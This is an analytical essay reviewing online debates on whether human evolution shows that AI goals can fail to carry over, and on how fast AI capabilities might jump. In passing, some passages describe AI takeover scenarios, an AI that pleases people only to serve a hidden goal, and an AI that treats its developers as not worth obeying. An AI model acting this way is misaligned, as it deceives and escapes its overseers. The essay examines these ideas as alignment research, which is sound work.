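Kulveit compares this to dogs. Chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, but nobody would conclude that their ancestors became chihuahuas because they had an unused reserve of these traits. Breeders selected for loyalty and harmlessness later.

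Archaeologists face the same problem. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews how genes and culture shaped each other among hominins, which are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. One example is a small projection on a palm bone that steadies the hand when it grips large tools. It appears in a *Homo erectus* fossil from 1.42 million years ago, while large hand-axes appear from about 1.8 million years ago. The projection may have made hand-axes possible, or the use of hand-axes may have favored people who had it. Key calls this a "chicken and egg" problem that will be hard to resolve without better evidence.

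### Language as data or as a discovery

Cannell thought that Kulveit was focusing on details and missing the main point. He argued that the animal channels are irrelevant because, without symbolic language, none of them can carry much general knowledge about the world. In his view, the important change comes when a species passes on enough new knowledge to outweigh what it loses when individuals die.

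Kulveit answered that this proved his point, because symbolic language is a different kind of innovation from a larger volume of data, and a species might come upon it suddenly. Old telephone wires could carry far more data than a voice call used, so connecting a modem at each end greatly increased the flow without changing the wires. Language could likewise have let human ancestors make better use of the brains and senses they already had. It would also have helped them coordinate with others of their own generation, for instance on a hunt.

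He added that people have taught sign language to apes, which suggests that ape brains are general enough for it. This example is weaker than he implies because, although apes have learned many individual signs, researchers have found little evidence that apes combine them by grammatical rules.

Laboratory studies partly support Cannell. Researchers ask chains of volunteers to make paper airplanes, baskets or hand-axes, with each person learning from the one before. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk, but they can also accumulate when nobody understands why a design works, as long as people copy the successful ones. The volunteers grew up with language, so the studies cannot show how much improvement a species without it would accumulate.

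Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, estimated when language became necessary. They scored how much different ways of learning, from distant observation to full explanation, would contribute to passing on each of 103 Stone Age cultural traits. They consulted specialists on the scores and looked for the simplest way of learning that would be enough. They concluded that people could explain things openly at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and speech together, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was a tipping point for modern language.

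These dates are inferences from how hard it seems to be to teach the skills, since speech leaves no direct trace. If they are right, language developed over hundreds of thousands of years. Even the tipping point lasted about 5,000 of Pope's generations, much longer than Kulveit's spell takes to spread.

### Accumulation in other animals

Recent work on animals supports Kulveit's claim that humans are not alone in building on what others have learned. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a puzzle box that took two steps to open, with no reward after the first. Untrained bees did not solve it on their own. The researchers trained demonstrators by temporarily rewarding the first step, and about a third of the bees then paired with a demonstrator learned to open the box without that reward. The bees could therefore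 learn from others something they would not have discovered alone. But humans taught the demonstrators the solution, so the experiment does not show that bees accumulate such knowledge in the wild.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance and the effects of parents on their young, which are mostly the channels Kulveit listed. They concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. They think human culture is distinctive because it can keep developing without limit. In remarks published by SciTechDaily, Morgan said that the other systems also accumulate changes but eventually run into constraints and stop.

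That is close to Pope's reply about saturation, and he is right that the animal channels level off. But Kulveit is also right that their existence makes the human case harder to explain, and saying that a channel has leveled off does not identify what limits it.

*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex 2022) offers one explanation. It distinguishes improving a technique that relies on known natural effects, such as making a sharper stone edge, from putting new effects to use, such as the heat of a fire. Improvements to a known technique run out, while using new effects keeps opening new possibilities. This fits Kulveit's picture of a search that finds one source of advantage after another, and fits less well with an account in which people gained mainly by keeping more of what they had learned.

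*The transition from animal to human culture* presents a specialist theory also close to Kulveit's. In this theory, animal culture is ancient and widespread but generally a dead end, which only the human genus escaped. The theory aims to explain how culture itself began to evolve. Specialists are still proposing and testing such theories, which supports Kulveit's claim that the cause remains unsettled.

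### When the jump happened

Commenters on Kulveit's post also disagreed about what needed explaining. One argued that Neanderthal stone tools did not advance in about 500,000 years, while *Homo sapiens* technology has accelerated throughout our species' 300,000 years. On this view, the jump came with *Homo sapiens*, perhaps because of a change in language.

Another commenter thought *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage at first. Early *Homo sapiens* lived as hunter-gatherers with much the same tools as their neighbors, spread widely out of Africa only about 55,000 years ago, and began farming about 12,000 years ago. This commenter considered farming a better candidate for a sharp turn and was struck that it arose independently in six places. They guessed that evolution had taken some 250,000 years to reorganize a large brain that early humans used poorly, but admitted that such changes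 would be hard to see in fossils.

The archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault measured how stone tools changed over the past 3.3 million years by counting the steps needed to make them, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). They also counted the steps in tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by random flaking, none of which requires cumulative culture. Until 1.8 million years ago, hominin tools took one to six steps, within the range of these comparison tools. From then until about 600,000 years ago they took four to seven, at most slightly above that range, and afterward five to 18. Paige and Perreault concluded that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

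Colagè and d'Errico's list of traits gives another view of the pace. Counting the traits by the period in which each first became established produces these rates:

| Years ago | New traits | New traits per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3–2.8 million | 7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8–2 million | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 million–600,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 600,000–400,000 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 400,000–300,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 300,000–200,000 | 4 | 4 |
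| 200,000–100,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 100,000–50,000 | 25 | 50 |
| Last 50,000 | 27 | 54 |

The rate rises after 600,000 years ago and more steeply after 100,000 years ago. It does not rise when *Homo sapiens* appears, about 300,000 years ago, and most of the increase comes long before farming. The numbers are rough because Colagè and d'Errico chose which traits to include, divided some categories more finely than others, and had far more surviving objects from recent periods.

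The list also counts against the claim that Neanderthal culture did not advance. It does not assign traits to species, but it dates adhesives made with heat to about 180,000 years ago, and Neanderthals made glue by heating birch bark.

Other measures give different dates for the turning points. *What the eastern African stone tool evidence tells us* sorts the region's tools by basic method of manufacture and finds two major changes, about 3.4 and 1.9 million years ago. Key describes the transitions between species and between technologies as gradual and overlapping.

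Knowledge could also survive for a long time without growing much. The Oldowan, an early and simple type of stone tool, lasted for about a million years. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in its African record long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill of making it. The toolmakers' knowledge outlived them, but it did not start to grow quickly, and Pope's account does not explain what later changed.

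### How much of Pope's argument survives

Pope replied that he had not set out to explain why humans were exceptional. He accepted that their rise depended on many other factors, such as living out of water and in an environment that favored progress. He claimed that an enormous, one-time inefficiency was necessary for the jump, even if it was not sufficient. If AI development has no inefficiency of comparable size, the same kind of jump cannot happen there.

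This argument is valid if its premise is true, and Pope doesn't need to give a complete history of human culture to make it. Kulveit objected that the premise had become too vague to test. He asked whether the energy stored in wood, which people released once they had fire, counts as such a resource. If it does, the resource includes anything useful that nobody has found yet, and Pope's calculations about wasted learning cannot show that AI development has nothing similar. If the resource includes only what brains learn and then lose, Pope has to show that this loss was the main bottleneck, which the archaeological evidence does not establish.

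Kulveit nevertheless shares Pope's skepticism toward strong conclusions from human evolution. In the comments under Pope's essay, he wrote that the failure of Pope's argument does not make evolution strong evidence for a sharp left turn. He thinks that ignorance about the human case mostly carries over to AI. He would consider a sudden jump more likely if AIs could start something like cultural evolution, because human culture found several large advantages fairly quickly. But he does not claim to know whether AIs could do this. On his view, forecasters cannot follow Pope in dismissing the human jump entirely, but they have no good basis for giving it much weight either.

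## Whether humans are a failure of alignment

Kulveit's doubts are about how human capabilities rose. Soares also cites humans as a case of goals failing to carry over, and whether he is right about that doesn't depend on what caused the rise. In October 2022, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he answered readers who had disputed the example and complained that they were conflating several claims. One is that people do not literally try to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade some of it for other things, which he hoped nobody would contest. Another is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness, the future would not be very good. He also believes that AIs will not by default share the universe with humanity out of niceness, but he left that argument for another time.

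Pope, Cannell and Sotala each reject the example for a different reason. Pope thinks it compares two separately trained systems, Cannell thinks humans are a success, and Sotala thinks fitness was never the target of selection.

### Offers a fitness maximizer would accept

Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the jobs this enjoyment once did, such as leading people to settle in safe places with plenty of food, and does them better. If losing a taste for art would put off potential mates, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for it. Soares would refuse, though anyone who cared only about fitness would accept. In a harsher version, someone offers to kill the reader and rearrange the reader's atoms into something that spreads the reader's genes as effectively as possible, which is about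 the best offer a fitness maximizer could get.

Specialists had reached the same view long before. One commenter explained that biologists used to model animals as fitness maximizers, mostly because it was a convenient simplification. In the late 1980s, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explicitly rejected this as a description of how animals and people decide. They proposed that minds contain many separate adaptations that respond to things that correlated with fitness in the past, such as food, mates and kin.

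Yudkowsky had drawn the contrast in an early essay, reproduced on the site Read the Sequences. He imagined agents who cared only about fitness. They would eat because they reasoned that reproduction requires food, and grandmothers would babysit until they became a net drain on resources, then kill themselves.

In the comments under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Shoshannah Tekofsky objected that she knew people, mostly women, who made all their major decisions around the number and quality of their offspring. Another commenter replied that a woman who maximized fitness would try to have other women carry her eggs, and might have thousands of children. A third, TekhneMakre, pointed out that sperm banks pay donors, whereas donors in a population of fitness maximizers would pay the banks.

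The sperm bank example is good but not perfect. Another reader found that banks accept only 1 to 10% of applicants, and that customers pass over many of those. Still, applying is easy, and few men do it. Tekofsky eventually marked her rebuttal, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, as out of date. She had counted anyone who does their best with the drives they have as an optimizer, and she learned from the discussion that others used the word more strictly.

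Soares's second claim is harder to defend. He argues that small mismatches grow when a powerful system pushes toward an extreme. For example, parents would still love children who had moved their minds onto computers and no longer had any DNA, so love could stop serving genetic fitness entirely. One commenter objected that this reasoning would make even harmless differences look catastrophic. If a person had an exact copy who differed only in valuing coffee enough to spend $40 a month on it, it would seem odd to conclude that either would ruin the world for the other. Only some kinds of mismatch would therefore be catastrophic, and the human case does not show which kind an AI would have.

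Soares grants that natural selection cannot want anything, and that nobody can say whether it "wanted" many descendants or many copies of a genome. This does not reassure him, because an AI might likewise regard its developers as too incoherent to have clear goals, and not worth obeying anyway.

### Separate training runs

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope denies that people who use contraception are, despite appearances, an example of a system that behaved well where it was trained and badly somewhere new. No one alive today learned their values in the ancestral environment. Each brain starts afresh and learns throughout life from its own rewards and prediction errors, so Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as different training runs.

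Let T(*D*) be the system that training on data *D* produces, and let A and B be the ancestral and modern environments. If an AI's goals failed to carry over, the same system, T(A), would behave well in A and badly in B. On Pope's account, the human case compares two systems, T(A) in A and T(B) in B. They differ because they learned from different data, which doesn't require either to have generalized badly.

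Pope later gave the example of a hypothesis that systems trained by reward simply do what their training taught them, without surprises. He thinks this is false, but closer to the truth than most LessWrong readers believe. The hypothesis is reassuring about AI. It also predicts that modern people will behave very differently from their ancestors, because each generation learns from different experiences. That difference is therefore no evidence against the hypothesis.

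Pope's description fits some human desires better than others. A child of hunter-gatherers who grew up in Tokyo would presumably want much the same career as other people there. But a newborn likes sweet things before learning anything about food. A taste for ice cream owes a good deal to inherited circuitry that natural selection shaped in A and that now operates in B, where sugar is cheap. Pope would answer that this circuitry, like the reward, is part of the training setup, and that AI developers write that part themselves.

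Mowshowitz objected in his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this argument treats the brain's learning as the whole system and disregards everything evolution contributed. The argument did not reassure him, because developers will also keep training new systems on new data. He does not think trouble requires the extreme failure to generalize that Pope argues against.

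Pope called this perspective baffling because he could not see where a system's alignment would come from if not from its training. He wrote that the closest AI counterpart to the brain's learning is the whole training process, including the data.

Pope is right that a difference between two training runs is not an example of one trained system failing in a new setting. His argument leaves open whether developers will train each new system well.

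### A goal nobody could represent

In the comments under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Pope gave a second explanation for the gap between human values and fitness. Because ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, selection could only favor reward circuitry that led people to value things they could recognize, such as children and status. It would be an enormous coincidence if the same circuitry also made people value fitness once scientists had defined it. Pope compared this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport only by shaping its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values during its training.

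James Payor, another commenter, denied that ancestral humans lacked anything like the concept of fitness. They could think about how many descendants they had and how powerful their family was, and he said he valued some of these things himself. He also doubted that gradient descent can adjust a network's values separately. Like selection, it makes whatever small changes improve the results, and he expected it to build up a mess. Pope answered that people do tend to value these related concepts, as his account predicts, and that ancestral humans still had no access to the concept of fitness itself.

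A later commenter objected that ancestral humans could certainly count grandchildren. The commenter argued that replacing all of a person's motives with a desire for grandchildren would increase their fitness today, and probably would have in the past. If lacking the right concept were the main obstacle, selection should have produced people who plan for grandchildren above all else.

Pope's account has a partial answer. Grandchildren arrive decades after the decisions that lead to them, and a brain learns poorly from such late and infrequent rewards. Selection could have worked around this by rewarding intermediate steps, which is roughly what the drives for sex, status and child care do. So the missing concept probably explains less than Pope claimed, and the difficulty of learning from distant results explains more. Developers face a version of this difficulty whenever they want an AI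 to pursue a goal whose success takes years to judge.

### Counting people

Cannell thinks humans are a success of alignment, though they are usually described as a failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by the number of copies of human genes. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, he gives humans a score of more than 10,000. The figure is plausible, since there are over eight billion people and probably fewer than 300,000 wild chimpanzees, a ratio of at least 27,000 to one. He says Soares commits the "naive engineer fallacy" by criticizing one detail of a design and ignoring how well the whole design performs.

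He adds that evolution did produce some people who consciously try to spread their genes. He cites the old nobility's concern with bloodlines, and later mentions men who went to great lengths, in some cases committing serious crimes, to father children by sperm donation. If other drives had failed too often, the genes behind this behavior would have become more common.

Cannell also proposes a test. If intelligence usually led species to stop having young, some earlier species should have become intelligent and then died out for that reason. Archaeologists have found no evidence of this, such as the ruins of elephant cities or traces of clever dinosaurs that suddenly disappeared.

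He acknowledges that our own species' survival is a biased sample, because people could not be around to ask the question if their ancestors had failed in this way. He thinks the absence of other failed species still counts as evidence, because observers could have found themselves surrounded by the remains of such species.

That depends on how many other species got far enough to fail. If *n* other species reached technological intelligence and each had a chance *f* of dying out as a result, the chance of finding no failures is

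(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The missing ruins suggest that technological intelligence is rare, but they give almost no information about how often it goes wrong. If there had been ten technological species and *f* were one half, the chance of finding no failures would be about one in a thousand, so the lack of ruins would be evidence that *f* is lower. But any species that succeeded should still be here, and there are none of those either. Unless every trace has vanished, *n* is zero, and the chance of finding no failures is 1 whatever *f* is.

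Commenters also argued about birth rates. One gave the world average as 2.3 children per woman, above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and expected groups with more children to replace those with fewer. Another thought culture would change too quickly for genes to catch up. Cannell refused to count predictions of future decline as evidence, because that would assume the doom the argument was meant to establish.

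### Gene A and gene B

TekhneMakre answered that Cannell used the wrong measure. Selection favors genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not genes that increase the total number of organisms, and the two can conflict. In his example, organisms that carry gene A reproduce slightly more than those that don't, but every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Organisms that carry gene B reproduce slightly less than those that don't, but every copy of B makes the whole species reproduce slightly more.

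Larger numbers show what happens. Suppose that each organism normally leaves one surviving offspring, which inherits its genes exactly. Carriers of A leave 10% more than the others, and if a share *p* of the species carries A, everyone's reproduction falls by 20% of *p*. The average number of offspring is then

carriers: 1.1 × (1 − 0.2*p*)
others: 1 − 0.2*p*

The harm is the same for both groups, so it cancels out, and the ratio of carriers to others grows by 10% every generation. A spreads from 1% of the species to 99% in 97 generations. Once every organism has it, each leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring, and the population shrinks by 12% per generation. After 50 more generations, less than 0.2% of it is left.

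If the effects of B are equally large, a species in which everyone carried it would grow by 8% per generation, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. But B's carriers always do worse than their neighbors, so they would fall from half the population to about half a percent within 50 generations.

TekhneMakre conceded that selection comes closer to favoring total numbers while a species still has room to expand. But once the species fills its niche, one gene can gain copies only by displacing others.

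Cannell replied that a gene like A could fail in the long run by being too successful. Groups and species also compete, and organisms have many defenses against genes that spread at the expense of the whole. TekhneMakre accepted that such competition exists but thought that nearly all the selection that builds complicated organs happens within species. He accused Cannell of looking at an extreme outcome and then deciding that the search had been for it all along.

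The example supports TekhneMakre's account of how selection works, but it does not show that humanity has done badly. Shares of a species' gene pool always add up to 100%, so the species as a whole cannot do well or badly by that measure. Cannell's measure counts only the total, and by it humanity has done extremely well. TekhneMakre's can show only whether particular people pass on as many of their genes as they could, and most people obviously do not.

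### Selection without a goal

The two continued the argument in October 2023 in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. Cannell put his case in symbols. Let W[0] be the world before human technology and W[T] the world now, let B be what brains value and E what fitness measures. Then

W[T] = opt(W[0], B) and E(W[T]) is large.

People reshaped the world to suit B, and the result scores very highly on E, so B and E cannot have differed much. He thought it irrelevant that many individuals fail to reproduce, because the same is true in most species, and selection works by trying variants, most of which fail.

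TekhneMakre answered that technology gives people power, which is useful for almost any purpose, and that more power has so far meant more people, whether or not anyone was aiming for that. He argued that what people do when they no longer need more power shows what they want for its own sake. He said that he, and he imagined others, would feel revulsion at a future made up only of copies of himself. He also hoped that DNA copies would eventually stop increasing. Cannell objected that calling the present success temporary assumed the conclusion. TekhneMakre replied that what people now say and feel about their intentions is evidence about the present.

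This reply shows that Cannell's formula does not measure goals. A company whose managers care only about their bonuses may still make its shareholders rich for many years, so the share price alone would not reveal what the managers care about. But the company's success does show that a difference in goals need not lead to disaster over the period in question, which is all Cannell needs for his claim about the past.

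During the dialogue, TekhneMakre gave up the word "misaligned". He agreed with Cannell that it was odd, though for a different reason. Evolution does not plan or prefer some distant futures to others, so humans have nothing to be misaligned with. He proposed "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. He kept "values-misaligned" for cases where an agent makes a second agent that overrides the first one's goals. He thought that humans are selection-misaligned and that an AI could be too, which kept the original argument in a clearer form.

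Cannell also conceded that his comparison between a species and a population of AIs breaks down if the first AI past some threshold suddenly takes over the world. That would be like one medieval person seizing control of the world by magic. He guessed there was a 50 to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, which leaves a large risk. He considers such a takeover unlikely and expects the variety within a population to average out individual failures. The averaging works only if the failures differ, so thousands of copies of one model with the same unintended goal would behave more like the medieval person than like humanity.

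Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, had gone further than Cannell. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, she wrote that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favors whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains. By that standard, she argued, a species that might spread to other galaxies is doing astonishingly well, even though its members rarely think about natural selection. She allowed for a large chance that humanity will wreck its prospects first.

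One reply was that this revives the idea that selection acts for the good of the group, when selection can favor individuals who drive their group to extinction. Another commenter was not surprised that humans want to survive and expand, because those things help with most other goals. The commenter would be much more optimistic about AI if people only needed it to want to survive. This is a good answer to Grace, because developers want an AI to care about things that are not useful for every purpose, and human persistence is no evidence that training can make it care about them.

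### Light moths and dark moths

Sotala accepted neither description. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait, and that the trait is the target. To show this, he imagined breeding peppered moths to be pale because he likes them that way. In the example, one gene has a light version and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies of the gene.

| Moths | Number | Allowed to breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
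|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light copies | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies. The original hundred moths had 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The fitness of the light version is therefore 5,400 / 120 = 45, and that of the dark version is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

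Sotala thinks it would be odd to say he was breeding these moths for fitness, because he was breeding them for lightness. The figures 45 and 32.5 measure how much he favored it. If he came to prefer dark moths, the dark version would have the higher fitness. Something similar happened in England, where dark moths spread in cities blackened by factory smoke and light ones returned after the air cleared. The same equations apply whether a breeder or a bird removes the moths.

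He adds that selection can reverse itself. Some bacteria make a toxin along with an antidote, and they spread by killing their competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favors bacteria that don't make it. Then the antidote becomes a waste too, and once no bacteria have it, making the toxin is an advantage again. An AI developer who wants a system to classify pictures does not keep changing the target like this. Sotala therefore expects an AI to pursue what its developers selected for more reliably than humans pursue fitness.

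One commenter agreed with most of the biology but not with the conclusion. A breeder can pick any color and then arrange the moths' lives to favor it, but in nature a color spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce in the surroundings they already have. The commenter therefore thought it reasonable to call survival and reproduction the target. The commenter also noted that shifting targets resemble reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its successes), especially when several systems compete. For example, a program learning the board game Go against copies of itself may first find a tactic that beats weak opponents, but the tactic stops earning rewards once every copy has learned to defend against it.

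Sotala answered that the program always gets rewarded for winning, even as its tactics change. He compared the bacteria to a program that gets rewarded for winning, then for losing, and then for winning again. But that comparison assumes the point in dispute, because if reproduction counts as winning, then making the toxin and dropping it are both tactics, as the commenter says. Another commenter noted that selection for a long coat in the cold and a short coat in the heat can equally well be described as constant selection for one conditional rule.

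The more important objection, which the red keys illustrated, is that selecting for one thing also selects for anything that produces the same results. Keeping the target constant does not help a breeder notice this. A character in *The Standard Analogy* recalls that breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbors lay less. The other character replies that a careful breeder could have foreseen it.

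### Family size before contraception

Sotala also disputes the history behind the contraception example, in which a desire for sex was enough to produce children until modern contraception became available. Children need years of care, so parents always had to want to keep them alive, and people limited their families long before that. He draws on an anthropology book about childhood. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, because moving constantly through dangerous jungle made it hard to look after many. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farmers, whose children could soon work, tended to have larger families.

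Sotala argues that selection gave people many desires and a way of weighing them according to circumstances. This weighing leads to small families where children are a burden and large ones where they are an asset. If life in a rich modern society is in some ways more like a forager's than a farmer's, as the economist Robin Hanson has suggested, then small families today are what this system would produce. Sotala also cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, leaving 78% who either had children or wanted them.

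This is good evidence against the claim that people suddenly stopped caring about children, but it is weaker against Soares, who never denied that people love them. A forager who gave up one infant so that an older child could live may well have left more descendants, but a wealthy couple who stop at one child because they like to travel probably leave fewer. Weighing desires in the same way can raise fitness in one setting and lower it in another, which is what Soares's example requires.

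In the comments, Sotala accepted a weaker version of the argument, that a trained system may keep pursuing whatever it learned to pursue even when the results no longer match what its makers intended. He rejected the other version, that human history gives strong reason to expect an AI's behavior to become almost unrecognizable.

His critic thought the weaker version was enough to produce a very sharp turn. Broad desires, such as curiosity or the fear of death, do not specify any particular action, so behavior can change completely when new actions become possible. For almost all of history, nobody could work toward eradicating a disease. Then people learned how and eradicated smallpox, without acquiring any new desire. Sotala replied that people from the distant past would have understood the motive and might have cheered the doctors. He thought people would generally be happy with an AI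 whose behavior changed only in ways like that.

Sotala's optimism assumes that an AI starts with good desires, such as a wish to end disease. The critic was worried about an AI that had pleased people all along because pleasing them served some other desire. The important question is which kind of desire AI training produces, and human history cannot settle it.

### The argument in the 2025 book

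Yudkowsky and Soares returned to evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". The book still uses contraception as an example but relies more on ice cream and the peacock's tail. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, summarizes the comparison as follows. It would have been hard to predict that humans would come to enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow huge colorful tails, and according to the book, it will be equally hard to predict what an AI will do once it has more power. Mechanize complains that the book offers this comparison instead of evidence and contains no testable theory.

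Unlike contraception, the peacock's tail is consistent with what selection favors, because peahens prefer males with impressive tails and a peacock that grows one leaves more young. The tail shows instead that the results of selection are hard to foresee. Ice cream is to some extent an example of both unpredictability and departure from what selection favors, since few would have guessed that people would want their fat and sugar frozen, and eating too much of it can harm them.

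*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post, criticizes the argument's reasoning, although its author partly agrees with the conclusion. The post compares the argument to predicting a war's casualties from the fact that most wars have killed fewer than a million people. That is a sensible starting point for the next war, but an absurd one for a war already in progress, when there are reports from the front. The post argues that evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but that experiments on real systems have now made it irrelevant.

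The post also argues that the book confuses two meanings of "gene": a stretch of DNA and a unit of inheritance that passes on a trait. If selection favored copies of the molecule, animals would fill their cells with spare DNA, which would take very few resources. They don't, because selection acts on traits. The post concludes that people who want descendants like themselves do, to some extent, want what selection favors.

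This weakens one of Soares's thought experiments, because children who moved onto computers but kept their parents' traits might count as a success after all. It doesn't affect the sperm bank example, because a donor's children would inherit his traits in the ordinary way.

The author also argues that no genome could reliably make every adult care about something as abstract as fitness, so evolution's failure to produce such a genome is very weak evidence about training a network directly. This extends Pope's point about the missing concept. The author suggests that fewer people might be alive today if a stronger desire for children had kept our ancestors from building communities and industries. A commenter didn't believe this and saw no way to measure it. The commenter wrote that current births are far above chance and far below the maximum, and that whether this counts as aligned is a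 matter of interpretation. The commenter would probably call an AI misaligned if it had the same relation to its training signal.

Other replies on the LessWrong copy of the post defended the underlying idea more than the example. One noted that gradient descent has no goals either, so evolution's lack of goals hardly matters. Another said that the argument never mentions evolution, which is only one piece of evidence for it. The post's author had already accepted that a selected system's goals can differ from what it was selected for, and objected only to drawing stronger conclusions from evolution.

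Yudkowsky and Soares therefore changed their examples and emphasis more than their argument. In 2022, Soares stressed that goals that looked sound would fail to carry over when capabilities leaped. The book puts more emphasis on how unpredictable a trained system's preferences are in the first place. But they still infer what gradient descent will do to AIs from what natural selection did to humans. According to one reader who found a critical review of the book persuasive, the book also does not distinguish precisely between a single training run and the whole course of AI development. The reader thought this was arguably fine in a popular book, but Pope's objection rests on that distinction.

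## Whether AIs that learn on their own will make capabilities jump

Forecasters who set human evolution aside still have to ask whether the way AI systems improve could make their capabilities jump. Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible but expects it to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture. Mowshowitz expects it to be abrupt enough to be dangerous. Byrnes thinks Pope leaves out most of what would let AIs go far beyond human knowledge.

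### Two routes to a fast takeoff

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes two feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. In one, AIs contribute to AI research, which produces better AIs, which contribute more. He expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AIs contribute more than people do. In the other, AIs seek out training data that will teach them something useful. For example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering might repeatedly gather and analyze biological data, very quickly, and outpace human scientists.

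Pope grants that both loops vaguely resemble human culture, since the output of one round becomes training material for the next. He expects a smaller jump because neither would suddenly release an optimizer several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also thinks people can experiment with early versions of both. He expects the gains to be less general, because an AI will have trouble mastering a new field without data from it, just as scientific theory stalls without new experiments.

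Mowshowitz asked why the speedup would not reach orders of magnitude. An AI that could do a human researcher's job would work at machine speed and in many copies. He accepted that AIs might take over some research tasks before others, which would spread the change out, but he didn't find that reassuring. Cultural transmission went on for tens of thousands of years before farming, farming for millennia before industry, and industry for centuries before the information age, which has lasted decades. A takeoff to vast superintelligence within a few years seemed to him "a sharp enough left turn".

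Each period in his list is roughly a tenth as long as the one before, so a takeoff lasting a few years would continue the pattern. Pope could therefore be right that no single step will match the change from genes to culture, and Mowshowitz could also be right that people will have very little time to react.

How much many fast copies would help depends on what they cannot speed up. Suppose AIs do 90% of research work 100 times faster, while the other 10%, such as waiting for large experiments to finish, takes as long as before. Research as a whole then goes

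1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9

times faster. If the slow part is only 1%, the answer is about 50. Mowshowitz's orders of magnitude require almost every slow step to disappear, but even a ninefold speedup would turn a decade of progress into about 13 months.

Mowshowitz also disputed the claim about generality. He argued that humans gained one ability at a time, ran into obstacles, and used their new abilities to get past them. If people became general by building better training material, as Pope says, then AIs that can build their own should become more general too. Pope's answer depends on how well an AI can build that material without help.

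### Sampling, judging and retraining

A system that can learn on its own can improve its lasting knowledge without new training data from people. Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, did something similar in chess by playing against itself. The rules determined who had won, so it always had reliable feedback.

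Pope thinks autonomous learning basically requires a system to be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. In his reply to Mowshowitz, he described a procedure that uses this gap:

1. Train a model on some data, so that its outputs cover roughly the range of skill found in that data.
2. Generate many outputs and keep the ones that a judge scores well. The judge can be a person, another model, or a program that runs the model's code and checks the result.
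3. Train a new model on the outputs that passed.
4. Repeat, perhaps with a better judge made from the new model.

If the judge accepts a share *a* of good outputs and a share *b* of bad ones, each round multiplies the odds of a good output by *a*/*b*. A judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones multiplies the odds by nine. Even a mediocre judge can therefore produce fast gains, as long as its mistakes are random.

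Mistakes that follow a pattern are much more harmful. Suppose 1% of the first model's outputs have a flaw that the judge cannot see, so it accepts all of them. If each new model reproduces the mix of outputs that passed, these invented numbers give:

| Rounds completed | Good | Hidden flaw | Plainly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 48% | 5% | 47% |
| 2 | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 87% | 12% | 1% |
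| 10 | 78% | 22% | almost 0% |
| 22 | 50% | 50% | almost 0% |

Output quality peaks after three rounds and then falls, because the judge accepts flawed outputs slightly more often than good ones. The judge's acceptance rate still rises, from about 90% after round three to 95% after round 22. Pope expects the procedure to stall this way in most fields, as the judge's scores eventually stop tracking what makes an output good.

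Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules always determine who won, and mathematics largely avoids it because a computer can check a formal proof. Pope called chess and other board games extreme outliers. He wrote that the world would look extremely different if a quick and reliable test could show which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better.

Mowshowitz mostly agreed with this description, but he thought a judge only has to be useful, not better than the model at producing answers. He also expected new models to inherit the judge's flaws and amplify them, as in the table. On both men's accounts, capabilities should rise quickly where answers are easy to check and unevenly elsewhere.

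### Generation, selection and accumulation

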